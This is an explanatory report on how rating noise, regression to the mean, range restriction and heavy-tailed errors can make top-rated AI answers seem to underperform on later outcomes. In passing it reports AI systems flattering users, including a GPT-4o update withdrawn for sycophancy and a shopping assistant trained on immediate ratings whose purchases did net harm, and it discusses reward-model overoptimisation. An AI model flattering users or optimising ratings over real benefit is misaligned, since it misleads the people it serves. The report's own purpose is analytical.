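# How measurement error can make human ratings and later outcomes seem to diverge at the top

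## Two explanations for disappointing top-rated items

People often rate something when they first encounter it, and someone checks later how much good it did. Suppose a team at a company that runs an AI assistant asks users to rate each answer on the spot, then asks them some weeks later whether it helped. The team does this for ten thousand answers. The hundred with the highest ratings helped more than the average answer, but much less than the team expected from their ratings.

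One explanation is that users approve of answers that do them little good, and those answers get the top ratings by pleasing people. The other is that every rating contains some luck. The highest of ten thousand ratings contain a lot of good luck, and luck on the day of the rating does nothing for the user three weeks later. The top-rated answers would then disappoint even if approval followed benefit perfectly.

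Some studies collect both immediate ratings and later outcomes. In the randomised trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They rated the conversation immediately and answered questions about their well-being two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed the advice, but at follow-up this group's well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. The trial compared randomised groups, so it doesn't show how people who had the best-rated conversations fared.

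### A model of one rating and one outcome

Write B for benefit, the good an item actually does. Nobody observes B without error. Give it mean 0 and variance 1 across items, so that B = 2 stands for an answer two standard deviations better than average. One rating of the item is then

R = B + g + e

and the later measurement is

Y = B + u.

The term g is the stable gap between approval and benefit, which remains however many times people rate the item. A flattering answer has a positive g, and it will please the next user about as much as the last. Sound advice to see a dentist may well have a negative g. In this report, true misalignment of approval and benefit means that g is not zero.

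The term e is transient noise, the part of a rating that would not recur in a new, independent rating of the same item. Examples are a careless click on five stars instead of three and, if the new rating comes from someone else, one user's personal dislike of bullet points. Averaging over all relevant raters and occasions removes e and leaves stable approval, A = B + g. If users would give an answer 1.5 on average, then A = 1.5, even if the only user who rated it gave it 3.

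Y is the delayed outcome and u is its error. For example, if a user gets good advice about sleep but loses her job a week later, her low well-being score at the follow-up reflects the job loss far more than the advice.

Statisticians call an error classical when it has mean zero and is independent of the true value and of all other errors. Careless clicks are classical if they land too high as often as too low, and equally often on good answers and bad ones. A rater who avoids giving bad answers low marks makes errors that are not classical, because they depend on how bad the answer is. In the basic model, e and u are classical. In the arithmetic below, every term is also normally distributed, and g has mean zero and is independent of B, though real gaps may not meet these conditions.

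The team's finding is a case of tail divergence, in which top-rated items have worse outcomes than their ratings, or the pattern among other items, would suggest. The divergence can be a shortfall, where the top group's outcome is lower than its rating, such as an outcome of 1.9 for a rating of 3.8. This comparison requires a common scale, so stars and well-being points would have to be converted first. The divergence can also be a bend, where the curve of outcome against rating flattens or turns down at high ratings. For example, outcomes might improve steadily up to a rating of 3 and then stop improving.

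### Two worlds with the same data

At one extreme, the noise world, g is absent and e has variance 1, so properly averaged approval equals benefit. At the other, the misalignment world, e is absent and g has variance 1, so users agree about every answer, but their approval partly reflects something other than benefit.

In both worlds R has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of answers have an average rating of 3.77. Their average benefit follows from a standard rule for normal variables:

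E[B | R = r] = r × Var(B) / (Var(B) + Var(g) + Var(e)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) derives the same rule for any proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. Here the fraction is one half, and the top 1% have an average benefit of 1.88. The formula depends only on the sum of Var(g) and Var(e), so it can't be used to separate the two.

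Nothing else in the data can distinguish the noise world from the misalignment world either. In both, a rating is benefit plus an independent normal quantity with variance 1. The two worlds therefore produce the same scatterplot of ratings against outcomes, the same correlation and slope, and the same outcomes for any top-rated group. A million more answers with one rating each would only make the estimates of these shared patterns more precise. The two worlds would still look the same if the team could observe the benefit, B, directly.

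Rating the same item again can distinguish between the two explanations, provided the new rating's errors are independent of the first's. For example, another user could rate the same answer without knowing the first score. The table shows the model's predictions for the top 1% of items by first rating, with a mixed case in the middle. These figures are calculated rather than taken from an experiment.

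| | Noise world | Half and half | Misalignment world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of g | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Variance of e | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First rating, top 1% | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Benefit, same items | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Second rating, same items | 1.88 | 2.83 | 3.77 |
| Reliability of one rating | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

If noise explains the disappointing results, a second rating of the same answers equals B plus new random error, which averages zero because nobody used it to select the answers. If the cause is misalignment, with raters rewarding flattery, the flattering answers will be overrated again the second time.

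Reliability, in the last row of the table, is the share of a measurement's variance that a fresh, independent measurement would reproduce, here (Var(B) + Var(g)) / (Var(B) + Var(g) + Var(e)). *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) lists consistency over time, across versions of a test and among evaluators as ways psychologists check it. Because the numerator includes the variance of the stable gap, reliability is perfect when there is no random error, even if that gap separates approval from benefit. This surprises people who assume that a reliable rating is a good one. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) distinguishes the two in a study where humans and a language model each annotated 50 research papers twice. The language model repeated its own judgments more consistently than the humans did, but the paper warns that such consistency can include the same bias on every run. High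 reliability would be bad news for the team with the disappointing answers, because it would rule out random measurement error as the explanation for a large shortfall.

The noise world also supplies examples for some terms that come up constantly in work on measurement error.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | The weakening of a slope or correlation by measurement error | Benefit rises by 1 per point of stable approval, but by only 0.5 per point of a single rating |
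| Range restriction | The drop in correlation that comes from looking only at a narrow slice of scores | Rating and benefit correlate at 0.71 over all answers and at 0.38 within the top tenth by rating |
| Heavy-tailed | Said of a distribution in which very large values are far more common than under any exponentially falling tail | Most raters err by a point or so, and a few misread the scale and err by enormous amounts |
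| Tail dependence coefficient | The limiting chance that an item is extreme on one measure, given that it is equally extreme on the other | The share of the top 1% by rating that is also in the top 1% by benefit, then of the top 0.1%, and so on towards zero |
| Deconvolution | Recovering the distribution of true values from noisy ones, given knowledge of the noise | Working back from a histogram of single ratings to a histogram of stable approval |

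### Regression to the mean

When two measurements correlate imperfectly, items picked for an extreme value on one are, on average, closer to the mean on the other. This is called regression to the mean, a name that goes back to Francis Galton. His *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886) compared the heights of 930 adult children from 205 sets of parents with the average of their two parents' heights, after multiplying every woman's height by 1.08 to put the sexes on one scale. On average, the children deviated from the population level of 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as their parents, so parents three inches above that level had children about two inches above it.

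Galton attributed the pattern to ancestry. A child inherits partly from remote ancestors, whose average is ordinary, and he compared the effect to diluting wine with a fixed proportion of water. But he also read his table starting from the children, and found that the parents of an exceptionally tall man deviated from the average only one-third as far as he did. Diluted inheritance can't explain this, because parents don't inherit from their sons. The pattern appears in both directions because the heights of parents and children are imperfectly correlated, and each comparison starts by selecting extreme cases from one group. Most very tall men have moderately tall parents, because such parents far outnumber very tall ones.

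The rating model has the same two-way property. The top 1% of answers by rating average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on ratings and 1.88 on benefit. The top 1% by benefit average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on benefit and 1.88 on ratings. Some of the most useful answers rank in the middle of the team's list.

Under both explanations, the benefit of top-rated items regresses relative to their first rating, so calling a shortfall "regression to the mean" doesn't show that noise caused it. The explanations differ only in what happens to a second rating. The literature on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, has a similar ambiguity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses "regressional Goodhart" for the case where the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so that selecting on the proxy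 also selects on the difference between them. That difference may be a passing accident or a fixed property of the item. Gao and colleagues study reward models, which are networks that predict which answer people would prefer. A trained network gives the same answer the same score each time, so the error labeled "noise" in their formula is a stable gap here.

### What hangs on the answer

If noise is the cause, the remedy is to collect more ratings. In the noise world, ranking by the average of four ratings per answer would raise the average benefit of the top 1% from 1.88 to 2.38, and unlimited ratings would raise it to 2.67. In the misalignment world, it would stay at 1.88 however many ratings the team added, because they would still select the most flattering answers.

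Transient noise in ratings of AI answers can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases, or 73.9% when their first preference was strong and 58.6% when it was slight. With only ten participants, these figures are rough. Still, the researchers had picked pairs with substantial differences, and each participant repeated their own judgments, so disagreement between people did not contribute to the inconsistency.

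Such noise also affects auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated most. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) traces this "winner's curse" from oil leases to AI leaderboards. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small test set. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on held-out questions by 13 to 20 points; with 256 items, it did so by 1 to 5 points. Larger test sets therefore reduced the overestimate, but they were less reliable at improving the choice of instructions. Real gains grew with the size of the test set on a question-classification task but not on a set of school mathematics problems.

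A stable gap between ratings and outcomes calls for measuring something different. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one shopping assistant on simulated customers' immediate ratings and another on ratings the simulated customers gave after learning how the purchase turned out. Real people then tested the assistants, about a hundred for each. Their immediate ratings were nearly equal, at 3.74 and 3.69 respectively on a five-point scale. Once they learned whether the product met their requirements, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. Purchases made with the first assistant had on average done slight harm (−0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, against 0.43 for the second). Noise is a poor explanation for these results, because averaging about a hundred ratings reduces the chance error to roughly a tenth of a point, and nobody had picked these conversations for their high ratings. It helped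 to ask people later, when they had different information, because additional immediate ratings would have confirmed the 3.74.

OpenAI seems to have had the same problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later because the model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers, and the users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it. OpenAI published no measurement of benefit, so the size of the gap between ratings and benefit is unknown. The company responded by changing the target, and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

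Even a real gap in ratings may shrink with exposure. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), an AI that sought a relationship with its users improved their mood in the moment by 2.53 percentage points more than one that avoided it. This advantage shrank from session to session, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve users' psychosocial health over a month. The timing of repeat ratings can therefore matter as well as their frequency.

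A shortfall alone fits both explanations, so the team should first calculate how much ordinary noise would affect its top group, allowing for errors in the outcome too. It then needs repeated ratings so that it can estimate the noise instead of guessing, and use the estimate to correct the slopes, correlations and curves. It should test whether a gap remains only after making these corrections. If it starts with the test, it will find a shortfall almost every time, even if users are right about everything on average.

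## The shortfall that ordinary rating noise produces

Suppose an answer gets a rating of 4 in the noise world, where benefit and transient noise are both normally distributed with variance 1 and approval contains no stable gap. The answer could have a benefit of 4 and no noise, or a benefit of 2 and noise of 2. The second combination is much more likely, because under a normal curve one extreme value is rarer than two moderate ones. The density of the first combination is proportional to exp(−4²/2), or exp(−8), and that of the second to exp(−2²/2 − 2²/2), or exp(−4), which is about 55 times as large.

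The same reasoning leads to the earlier rule for expected benefit. Let the noise have variance v. An answer with rating r and benefit b must have had noise of r − b, and the density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−b²/2 − (r − b)²/2v).

Seen as a function of b, this is a normal curve with its peak at b = r/(1 + v), and the peak of a normal curve is also its mean. Since benefit has variance 1, the fraction 1/(1 + v) is the reliability of the rating. For ratings with an average of μ instead of zero, the rule becomes

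expected true value = μ + reliability × (rating − μ).

This is Kelley's formula. *Kelley's Paradox* (2000) traces it to Truman Kelley, who proposed it in 1927 to estimate an examinee's true score from a test. If answers average 3.6 stars and ratings have a reliability of 0.5, the best estimate of the true score of an answer rated 4.8 is 4.2.

Kelley's "true score" is the average an examinee would get over endless parallel versions of the same test. The counterpart for an AI answer is stable approval, A. Kelley's formula corrects for random error in a rating but not for any stable difference between approval and benefit, so it predicts benefit only if the two agree.

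Ratings need correcting even when they have no bias. *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) distinguishes the average rating of answers with a given true value from the average true value of answers with a given rating. Answers with a true value of 2 have an average rating of 2 because the errors cancel, so the line of ratings on true values has a slope of 1. But in the noise world, answers with a rating of 2 have an average true value of only 1, because the line of true values on ratings has a slope equal to the reliability. Anyone who picks answers by their ratings needs the second line to estimate the answers' true values.

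Kelley's formula halves the mean squared error in the noise world, from 1 to 0.5, but it pulls every estimate towards the average, even for the few answers that deserve their ratings. An answer with a true value of 3 gets an estimate of 1.5 on average. Brennan also points out that an examinee has one regressed score for each group they belong to. If medical answers average 3.2 stars and recipes average 4.0, a five-star medical answer regresses to 4.1 and a five-star recipe to 4.5 (with a reliability of 0.5 in both groups). An answer about low-salt cooking could belong to either group, and statistics alone can't determine which to use.

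### How large the shortfall is

In the noise world, the top group has an average rating of 3.77 and an average benefit of 1.88 when each answer is rated once. The table shows the same calculation for more precise ratings.

| Top 1% by rating, noise world | One rating | Average of four | Perfect rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance | 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Reliability | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average rating | 3.77 | 2.98 | 2.67 |
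| Average benefit | 1.88 | 2.38 | 2.67 |

With one rating per answer, the shortfall is about 1.9 standard deviations of benefit, or half the rating. Averaging four ratings per answer reduces the shortfall to 0.6, because the selected answers are better and their ratings are less inflated. A drop in top ratings after a team starts averaging does not by itself mean that the answers have got worse.

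Health researchers use the same arithmetic for patients picked for a high first measurement. Linden (2013), in *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives*, tested it on simulated yearly costs with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. When the two years correlated at 0.50, the costliest fifth of patients became $945 cheaper in the second year with no treatment at all, and the formula matched the simulation to within a dollar. Linden also plots real costs for chronically ill members of a health plan during two years when no programme for their diseases was running. The costliest fifth averaged roughly $20,000 to $27,000 in the first year, depending on the disease, and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. A programme launched between those years would have looked like a triumph. (Some of these patients may really have got better, of course, so "noise" here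 includes real but temporary illness.)

In decision analysis, the optimizer's curse is the disappointment that follows from taking the best of many estimates at face value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, recommend combining each estimate with a prior estimate of value, which for normal variables amounts to Kelley's formula. If every answer has the same number of ratings, this changes how good the team expects its picks to be but not which answers it picks, because the formula moves all ratings towards the same mean by the same proportion and so preserves their order. With unequal numbers of ratings, the order can change. In the noise world, a single rating of 4 shrinks to 2.0, while an average of 3 over four ratings shrinks only to 2.4, so the answer with the lower average is expected to be better.

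### A shortfall without a bend

Normal noise multiplies the slope of benefit on rating by the same factor at every rating. In the noise world, answers rated 1 have an average benefit of 0.5, answers rated 2 have 1.0, and answers rated 4 have 2.0. Each extra point of rating goes with half a point more benefit on average, at the top as much as in the middle. The shortfall still grows from 0.5 at a rating of 1 to 2.0 at a rating of 4, which on a chart can look like ratings and benefit diverging at the top. Answers rated −4 have an average benefit of −2, so answers at the bottom are better than they look.

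A bend therefore needs some other cause. This was how Gao and colleagues used the identity in 2022, when they wrote it for reward models. Let X be the true reward and X̂ = X + Z the score from a model with independent noise Z. Then

E[X | X̂ = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

This is Kelley's formula again, except for the term E[Z], which subtracts any upward bias common to all scores. The proof requires X to be normal. If Z is normal too, the identity is exact. If Z has another distribution but stays within a narrow band around its mean, the identity holds approximately, with an error that shrinks faster than the variance of Z as the band narrows.

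Under these conditions the true reward has to keep rising with the score, but in the researchers' experiments it rose at first and later fell. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment, and its score served as the true reward. Smaller models learned to imitate it, and the researchers optimised answers against the smaller models' scores. They concluded that either the noise violated the assumptions or something else was going on, and they thought the main cause was that optimisation had pushed the answers outside the range on which the smaller models had trained. The language models came from the GPT-3 series, so the curves are dated, but a downturn still implies a cause other than ordinary noise.

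The identity also implies that one number, the reliability, fixes the whole relation between rating and benefit. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this claim in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, and used each in turn as the truth for the others. Assuming normal scores and normal noise, they derived how much overoptimisation to expect at each level of accuracy. But models with similar accuracy behaved quite differently once a language model was optimised against them, so an overall measure of error was not enough to predict what happened at high scores.

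Kelley's formula can also mispredict people's scores when the data are skewed. Linden applied it to 118 members of a control group who filled in a health questionnaire twice, three months apart. The formula predicted that the 34 with the worst scores would improve by 3.38 points, but they improved by 8.28 without any intervention. So a shortfall larger than the formula predicts may only mean that the noise or the true values aren't normally distributed. Non-normal noise can also produce bends.

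### Three baselines for the top group

Whether the top hundred answers did "worse than expected" depends on what the team expected. It could compare their outcomes with any of three baselines:

- **Face value.** The outcome should equal the rating, once both are on a common scale.
- **The fitted line.** The outcome should lie on the ordinary regression line of outcomes on ratings.
- **The noise-corrected line.** The outcome should lie on the line of outcomes on stable approval. Its slope is the fitted slope divided by the reliability.

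The table applies each baseline to the top 1%. It uses the model's exact values, so it leaves out the sampling error a real team would face.

| Predicted outcome, top 1% | Noise world | Misalignment world |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Fitted line | 0.5 × 3.77 = 1.88 | 0.5 × 3.77 = 1.88 |
| Noise-corrected line | 1 × 1.88 = 1.88 | 0.5 × 3.77 = 1.88 |
| Actual average outcome | 1.88 | 1.88 |

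People use face value as the baseline without noticing, and the top group falls short of that baseline in both worlds. This mistake can make noise look like a discovery. In research on unconscious mental processes, some experimenters pick participants who scored at or below chance on an awareness test, then report that these people perform better than their awareness would suggest. *Regressive research* shows how noise alone can produce this result. In its illustration, the lowest quarter on one measure averaged −1.28 standard deviations on that measure but only −0.35 on the other.

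The top group falls exactly on the fitted line in both worlds. The line already reflects both the noise and the stable gap, so agreement with it doesn't show whether users approve of the right answers. The line is still useful for finding a bend, which would put the top group below it. For that purpose, the team should fit the line to the other 9,900 answers and extend it, because including the top group would pull the line towards that group.

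Only the noise-corrected line differs between the worlds. Its slope is 1 in the noise world and 0.5 in the misalignment world, where each extra point of stable approval brings only half a point of benefit. To use this line, the team has to correct both the slope and the position of the top group, which belongs at its stable approval (1.88 in the noise world) and not at its first rating (3.77). Someone who corrects the slope to 1 but still reads the line at 3.77 will find a shortfall of about 1.9 in the noise world, even though approval and benefit agree perfectly there.

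Even a corrected slope of 1 doesn't prove that the gap is zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the gap to depend on the goal. For normal variables, they show that the expected goal among items above a high threshold approaches a fixed multiple of the threshold. In this report's notation, the multiple for stable approval is

(Var(B) + Cov(B, g)) / (Var(B) + Var(g) + 2 Cov(B, g)).

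If g has variance 0.25 and a covariance of −0.25 with benefit, this equals 1. Users then underrate very good answers and overrate poor ones, perhaps because they can see only part of what makes an answer useful. But the gap is unrelated to how much they approve, so the answers they like best are, on average, as good as they think. The gap is real but produces no shortfall, so comparing top-rated answers with their outcomes will never reveal it.

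### Why correlations weaken among the best items

A team might check whether ratings still predict outcomes among its best answers by comparing correlations. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 over all ten thousand answers but 0.18 within the top hundred. This drop doesn't show that ratings stop working at the top, because range restriction alone would produce it even if the relationship between ratings and outcomes were the same at every rating level.

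Let ρ be the correlation over all items, and let k be the standard deviation of ratings in the selected group divided by their standard deviation over all items. The correlation within the selected group is

ρk / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²k²).

The noise world gives a correlation of 0.50 if the outcome's error u also has variance 1. Applying the formula to it gives these values:

| | All answers | Top quarter | Top 1% |
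|---|---|---|---|
| k, the relative spread of ratings | 1 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Slope of outcome on rating | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The correlation between ratings and outcomes depends on how much of the variation in outcomes goes with the ratings. At every rating, outcomes scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 1.22. Across all answers, differences in rating add further variation with a standard deviation of 0.71. Within the top 1%, the ratings are so similar that this figure falls to 0.22 while the scatter stays the same, so the correlation is weaker.

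The effect is familiar from selection tests, where employers see job performance only for the people they hired. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) calculates that a test correlating at 0.50 with performance among all applicants would correlate at 0.29 among the top 30% and 0.21 among the top 5%. *Direct Selection* gives a real example, using 668 people who took two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Their scores correlated at 0.66 overall and at 0.43 among those with more than 1200 on the SAT. The spread of SAT scores in that group was 0.51 of the full spread, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.41 for that ratio.

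Selecting on one test can make it look like a worse predictor than a second test, even when it is the better one. In Dunbar and Linn's figures, the second test correlates at 0.50 with the selection test and at 0.45 with performance, which is weaker than the selection test's own correlation with performance. Among the top 5% on the selection test, however, the second test correlates with performance at 0.30 and the selection test at 0.21, because selection narrows the range of scores more on the selection test than on the second test. Similarly, if the team picks its best answers by user ratings and then finds that an expert's scores predict outcomes better within that group, it can't conclude that the expert is the better judge.

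The formula assumes that the relation is linear with equal scatter throughout, and that selection depends on the predictor alone. *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated* (Gross and Fleischman) sets out these conditions for using the formula in reverse, to recover the full correlation from the restricted one. The second condition fails if, for example, users who got nothing out of an answer ignore the follow-up survey. Selection then depends on the outcome, which lowers the slope as well as the correlation.

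With normal variables, the correlation keeps falling as the group gets more select. In the noise world, the correlation between one rating and benefit is 0.71 over all answers, 0.30 in the top 1% and 0.25 in the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that the correlation tends to zero while the expected value of the goal rises without limit, and they call this "benign" Goodhart. Their proof that the goal keeps rising assumes that it varies more than the discrepancy, which is true in the noise world once the team averages two or more ratings. Ratings become less and less useful for ranking the very best answers against each other, but a stricter cut-off still selects better answers.

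So the team should look at the slope within the top group, which range restriction doesn't change. But a narrow range of ratings makes the slope hard to measure. With a hundred answers in the top 1%, the standard error of the slope is about 0.28. If noise alone produces the shortfall and the true slope is 0.5, the team could easily get an estimate anywhere from about −0.05 to 1.05, and more than half the time it would not differ significantly from zero. The top quarter contains 2,500 answers and a wider range of ratings, which reduces the standard error to about 0.035. With that precision, the team can detect a bend that begins around the top quarter but will mostly miss one confined to the top hundred answers.

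## Rare large errors and lenient raters

Normal noise shrinks every rating by the same factor, so it produces a shortfall but does not bend the curve of benefit against rating. Real rating errors need not be normal. Most users may be off by half a point, while a few misread the scale or click without reading and are off by four. Such errors can make the curve flatten or turn down even when approval and benefit agree perfectly.

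### A few careless raters

Suppose approval equals benefit, and 97% of ratings have normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 3% come from careless users, whose noise has a standard deviation of 4. Every answer is equally likely to get a careless rating. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment.

| Rating | Share of these ratings that are careless | Expected benefit | Expected benefit with normal noise of the same reliability |
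|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4% | 1.55 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 19% | 1.98 | 1.74 |
| 4 | 76% | 0.95 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.34 | 2.90 |

Each expected benefit is a weighted average of two predictions. Kelley's formula predicts a benefit of 0.8r if a careful user gave the rating r, but only r/17 if a careless user did, because careless noise has 16 times the variance of benefit. The weights depend on how often each kind of user gives such a rating. Careful users' ratings have a standard deviation of 1.12 across answers, so a 5 is 4.5 standard deviations above their average and they almost never give one. Careless users' ratings have a standard deviation of 4.12, so they give a 5 fairly often.

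Among the team's ten thousand answers, about 105 would have ratings above 3, and careless users would have given 70 of those ratings. These 105 answers would have an average benefit of 1.11, compared with 1.76 for the roughly 346 answers rated between 2 and 3. The team would see its best-rated group do worse than the group below it, and might well conclude that users love answers that don't help them.

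The reliability of these ratings is 0.58. If the team knew only that figure and assumed normal noise, it would predict a benefit of 2.90 at a rating of 5, more than eight times the correct value. It would also predict too little benefit at a rating of 2. Reliability alone is therefore not enough to predict what happens in the tail.

Statisticians have long used this kind of mixture to describe outliers. According to *A New Bayesian Approach to Robustness Against Outliers in Linear Regression* (2016), Box and Tiao proposed it in 1968, using one normal distribution for ordinary errors and another with a larger variance for outliers.

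### What an extreme rating reveals about benefit

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general results about which kinds of error make selection fail. The paper studies reward models, but its set-up is the same: a score is the sum of a true value, B, and an error, e. It selects items for which B + e exceeds a threshold t, and works out how the average B of the selected items changes as t rises.

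Their Theorem 5 describes failure. It assumes that B and e are independent and that three further conditions hold:

- B has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential. For two independent draws e₁ and e₂, the ratio P(e₁ + e₂ > x) / P(e > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- The tail of B is sufficiently lighter than the tail of e. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ × P(B > t) / P(e > t) tends to 0.

Then E[B | B + e ≥ t] tends to E[B] as t rises. With a high enough threshold, the selected items are almost no better on average than items picked at random.

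Theorem 6 gives conditions for success. It also assumes that B and e are independent, but it requires the error's tail to fall so fast that P(e > t + 1) / P(e > t) tends to 0 as t grows, as it does for normal noise. If B has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[B | B + e > t], the average B among cases where B + e exceeds t, tends to infinity.

Subexponential is a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed. For large x, the chance that at least one of two draws exceeds x is about 2 × P(e > x). The subexponential condition therefore implies that a very large sum almost always contains one very large draw rather than two moderately large ones. When benefit and error have different tails, the large part is usually the one with the heavier tail.

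For example, suppose benefit is normal and the noise follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose density falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for large x. A rating of 10 could come from a benefit of 5 and noise of 5, or from a benefit of 0 and noise of 10. The second combination is about 20,000 times as likely. Under normal noise, moderate amounts of both were the more likely explanation.

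The proof of Theorem 5 divides the possible values of B into four regions, using a boundary h that grows slowly with the threshold t:

- **B below −h.** Such items are rare, and they need an error even larger than t to get through.
- **B between −h and h.** The tail of the error is so flat here that a slightly better item has almost no advantage. The selected items keep nearly the same spread of benefit as before selection.
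- **B between h and t − h.** Benefit and error would both have to be fairly large, which is improbable.
- **B above t − h.** Benefit would have to be extreme, but its lighter tail makes this much rarer than an extreme error.

Almost all the selected items therefore come from the second region, and their average is close to the average of all items.

Some kinds of noise, such as Laplace noise, are too heavy-tailed for Theorem 6 and too light-tailed for Theorem 5. The density of Laplace noise falls by a constant factor with each extra point. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also covers this kind of noise, for true values that have an upper and a lower limit. With independent normal error, the expected true value at an extreme score approaches the best possible value. With Laplace error it levels off somewhere between the average and the best, and with heavy-tailed error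 it returns to the average.

The reason is how much rarer errors become with each extra point. An answer that is one point better needs one point less error to reach the same rating. Under standard normal noise, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the better answer has a large advantage, which grows with the rating. Under Laplace noise with variance 1, the factor is 4.1 at every size of error. Under the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times rarer than an error of 9. This factor shrinks towards 1 for larger errors, so a very high rating gives almost no information about benefit.

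Laplace noise alone can thus flatten the curve. If benefit is normal and the Laplace noise has variance 1, the reliability is 0.5, as in the noise world. Expected benefit is 1.10 at a rating of 2, 1.34 at 3 and 1.41 at 4, and it stays at 1.41 at higher ratings. With normal noise, expected benefit would be 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 at those ratings and would keep rising.

Gui and colleagues also show that the curve cannot turn down if the error is independent and "log-concave", meaning that the logarithm of its density falls at least as steeply the further it is from the center. Normal and Laplace errors are both log-concave. The error from a mix of careful and careless raters is not, because the logarithm of its density falls steeply at first and then less steeply where most errors come from careless raters.

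These limits may lie far outside any real scale. Careless noise in the example is still normal, so by Theorem 6 the expected benefit must eventually rise without limit. It falls to a low of 0.33 at a rating of about 5.3, then climbs by 1/17 of a point per point of rating, so it returns to 2 only at a rating of 34. A predicted decline can also be slow to appear. Gui and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring item out of up to 512. When the errors followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, choosing from more items eventually made the choice worse. The theory predicts the same decline with 30 degrees of freedom, but it had not begun at 512 items.

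A small sample can also hide a bend. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect confined to a small top fraction δ of scores has little effect until the selection picks one item out of roughly 1/δ. In the careless-rater example, a pilot study with 200 answers would contain about two ratings above 3, so the curve would look normal and the team would see the bend only after scaling up.

### An older Bayesian result

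Bayesian statisticians have studied the same problem as a conflict between sources of information. Here the prior is the distribution of benefit across answers, and a rating is an observation. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of this work, including papers by Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979. In normal models, the estimate is a compromise between the two sources and may be implausible under both. In heavy-tailed models, the estimate typically moves towards one source, and the other loses influence, sometimes all of it, as the conflict becomes more extreme.

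The best estimate of the benefit of an answer with an extremely high rating is close to the average benefit if noise has the heavier tail, but close to the rating itself if benefit has the heavier tail and the noise is normal. In a field where a few items are enormously better than the rest, shrinking the top ratings by Kelley's formula could therefore lead people to discard the most valuable ones.

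Statisticians sometimes choose heavy tails on purpose. *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes* (Andrade and Omey, 2012) uses the class of distributions in Theorem 5 so that a conflict resolves in favour of the more credible source. The team could do the same and rank answers by expected benefit instead of rating. With careless raters, this would move an answer with a single rating of 5 below an answer with a single rating of 1.

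### Lenient raters and different uses of the scale

Even careful raters differ in how lenient they are. Suppose every rating has normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and one rater in ten also adds 2 points to every rating they give. Each answer gets one rating from a randomly assigned rater. The lenient raters raise every answer's average approval by the same 0.2, so they don't favour any answer on average.

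About 218 of ten thousand ratings exceed 3, and 85% of these come from lenient raters. The average benefit of the 218 answers is 1.50. If the team first subtracted each rater's offset and then took the top 218, the average would be 2.14. These are calculated values.

The offset also makes the relationship between ratings and benefit nonlinear. Well below a rating of 1, nearly all ratings come from ordinary raters, and benefit rises by 0.8 points for each extra point of rating. Around a rating of 2.4, the slope falls to 0.16, because a higher rating there is evidence of both a better answer and a lenient rater. Above 5 or so, almost every rating comes from a lenient rater, and the slope returns to nearly 0.8. If the offset were 3 points instead of 2, then near 2.4 benefit would fall as ratings rose.

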